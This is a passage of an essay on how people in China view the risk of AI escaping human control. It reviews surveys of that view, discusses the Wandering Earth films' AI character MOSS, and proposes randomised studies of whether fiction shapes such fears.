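Some people who imagined machines replacing humans did not fear it. One Zhihu user wrote in 2014 that civilisation would probably have to move from flesh to silicon to survive for 100,000 years, and Liu told the People's Daily something similar in 2026.

People who write about "AI ethics" are likely to have some worries already. Mao and Shi-Kupfer mention earlier research on about 140,000 articles about AI in general, from 2015 to 2018. It found that WeChat authors wrote about AI much as the People's Daily's website did, with a lot about economic benefits and little criticism. Fear of losing control was therefore noticeable in the small debate about ethics but made up very little of what people wrote about AI overall.

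More recent posts have a different tone. *Affective counterpublics under constraint* (Zhang, 2025) covers 20,037 Weibo posts about AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions mostly wrote about complying with the rules, while ordinary users expressed eight emotions and especially favored satire.

Moderation also affects which posts researchers can count. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars. The idea that fiction shelters views people cannot state openly depends on such restrictions on plain speech about AI, but these removals concern road accidents, not AI escaping human control.

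### What surveys have asked

Few surveys have asked people in China directly about an AI catastrophe. The closest recent one is by the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, which questioned 2,000 adults online in July and September 2025 for its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). Respondents rated how threatening 17 challenges were to China, including "Uncontrolled General Artificial Intelligence and Super Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Reality".

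About 29 percent of respondents rated uncontrolled AI a high or very high threat, and more than a third rated it low or very low. It ranked thirteenth, with an average score of 2.86 out of 5. Competition with the United States ranked first with 3.60, while nuclear war scored 2.66. Since hardly anyone thinks a nuclear war would be harmless, people must have partly based their ratings on how likely each threat was. A low score for uncontrolled AI could likewise mean that people thought it unlikely rather than harmless.

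In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University how worried they were that AI machines "could eventually pose a threat to the human race". Only 17 percent were worried and 64 percent were not, although half expected AI to become more intelligent than humans one day.

The students' answers depended heavily on the question. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI with the wrong goals came last, as it had in a similar poll of American adults. But when they chose the most concerning risk of AI, existential risk received the second-most first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. These answers are compatible, because someone can think AI is unlikely to end humanity and still consider that outcome the worst thing it might cause.

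Students at two elite universities are a poor guide to the whole country. They received a few yuan each through their WeChat accounts, and Corvino and Li warn that some people may give safe answers for fear of the authorities. That fear would affect answers about surveillance more than answers about extinction, yet the students still named surveillance as their main concern.

GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) covers more countries but uses a much vaguer question. In July and August 2025, GlobeScan asked 31,960 people in 33 markets how serious a problem "the dangers of artificial intelligence" were. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults, 13 percent in China answered "very serious", compared with 40 percent in the United States. Censorship may lower the Chinese figure, but the figures were about as low in Italy (13 percent) and Japan (12 percent), where the press is much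 freer.

People in China express even more enthusiasm when asked broader questions about AI. In an Edelman survey that Semafor reported in *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025), 54 percent of people in China embraced greater use of AI, against 17 percent in the United States. The largest Chinese survey found more mixed feelings. In *Chinese Citizens' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Tang, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) analysed answers collected in 2024 from 15,149 people aged 18 to 69. Asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, 31.6 percent were more hopeful than worried, and 48.4 percent were equally hopeful and worried. The ten main questions covered jobs and housework but not catastrophe.

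None of these surveys seems to have asked people what films they had watched or what fiction they had read.

### Enjoying MOSS without fearing AI

Someone can be optimistic about AI and still enjoy watching MOSS try to wipe out humanity, just as people who enjoy films about plane crashes still fly. When asked in a survey about the benefits and harms of AI, most people think of their phone or their job. The disaster MOSS causes is one that might happen decades from now, and in both films people survive it. A viewer could reasonably conclude that AI is dangerous and that brave people will deal with it.

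Optimism in a survey may also hide some fear. *China's Last Bus*, a 2026 essay in Asterisk, cites Stanford University's finding that more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents think AI does more good than harm. It argues that optimism and fear can look the same from outside in a country that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. For example, someone who rushes to learn AI tools for fear of losing her job would look like an enthusiast in most surveys.

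A film could also affect its viewers without changing the national figures much. The prequel's ticket sales equalled roughly 6 percent of China's population. If it had made one viewer in ten newly worried about AI, the share of worried people in the country would have risen by about

0.06 × 0.10 = 0.006,

or 0.6 percentage points. A survey of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about two points either way, so it would miss the change. People who watched the film later at home would add to the effect, but probably not enough to make it obvious.

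### Why a correlation would not be enough

If a survey found that people who had seen the Wandering Earth films were more afraid of AI, that would not show that the films had caused their fear. People who already worried about AI might have been keener to see a film about it. An interest in technology could also have led people both to watch science fiction and to read news about AI that frightened them. Official warnings might have frightened the same people at about the same time.

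Studies outside China disagree on whether fiction is even associated with fear. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson asked 287 people in 2011 which of twelve robot films they had seen, and found that those who had seen more felt more positive about robots. In *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 Americans and found that people who watched more science fiction were more likely to support uploading minds into computers, as Tu does in the prequel. In both studies, fans of the genre may already have liked technology.

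Asking people directly what shaped their views is no better, because people are not very good at knowing where their opinions came from, and a film is easier to remember than years of headlines. In a survey of students outside China, Negi (2026) found that 67.5 percent called science fiction films a primary influence on their views of AI. The students were hopeful about AI in healthcare but worried about losing control of AI. Negi recommends following people over time.

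### A study that could settle it

Researchers have already tested other effects of science fiction in China. PsyPost's *Science fiction may help foster a sense of global solidarity* describes three studies there in which exposure to science fiction made people identify more with humanity as a whole. In April 2026, Meijuan Zhang (2026) showed 635 Chinese adults information about AI risks from different sources, such as scientists, governments or AI companies, and measured their fear of AI. A similar experiment could test whether fiction affects this fear by including a film as another source.

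Researchers could use the third Wandering Earth film, due in February 2027, to test whether fiction changes views of AI risk. In January, they could ask several thousand people how likely an AI system is to escape human control and how bad that would be. They could then give free tickets to half of them, chosen at random, and ask everyone again after the Lunar New Year holiday and six months later. The random choice means the two groups should start with the same interests and see the same news.

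Some people would ignore the ticket, and others would buy their own, so the researchers would have to adjust for attendance. Suppose 70 percent of the first group saw the film and 40 percent of the second, and that afterwards 33 percent of the first group were worried about losing control of AI, against 30 percent of the second. The ticket made the difference for only 30 people in every 100, so the film's effect on those people would be

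(33 − 30) ÷ (0.70 − 0.40) = 10 percentage points.

This assumes that a free ticket affects people's worries only by getting them to the cinema. The study would also need nearly 4,000 people in each group, far more than took part in Zhang's experiment, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point difference.

A smaller experiment could test whether MOSS itself, rather than the disaster scenes, makes viewers worry about AI. One group would watch scenes with MOSS, another would watch disaster scenes without it, and a third would read a plain article about the same AI risk. If the article worried people as much as the MOSS scenes did, that would suggest fiction has no special power to make people consider the risk.

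Because people may answer cautiously, researchers could show them a list of worries and ask only how many they have, not which ones. Half would see a list that includes losing control of AI, and the other half would see the same list without it. The difference between the two averages gives the share of people who worry about losing control of AI, without anyone having to admit to it.

Xu's complaint would be harder to test, because a rise in worry is only "needless panic" if the danger is small, and an opinion survey can't establish whether it is. Researchers could still check whether viewers form false beliefs, such as that an AI must hate people before it can harm them. But a study in 2027 could not show how MOSS affected audiences in 2019, most of whom had never used a capable chatbot.
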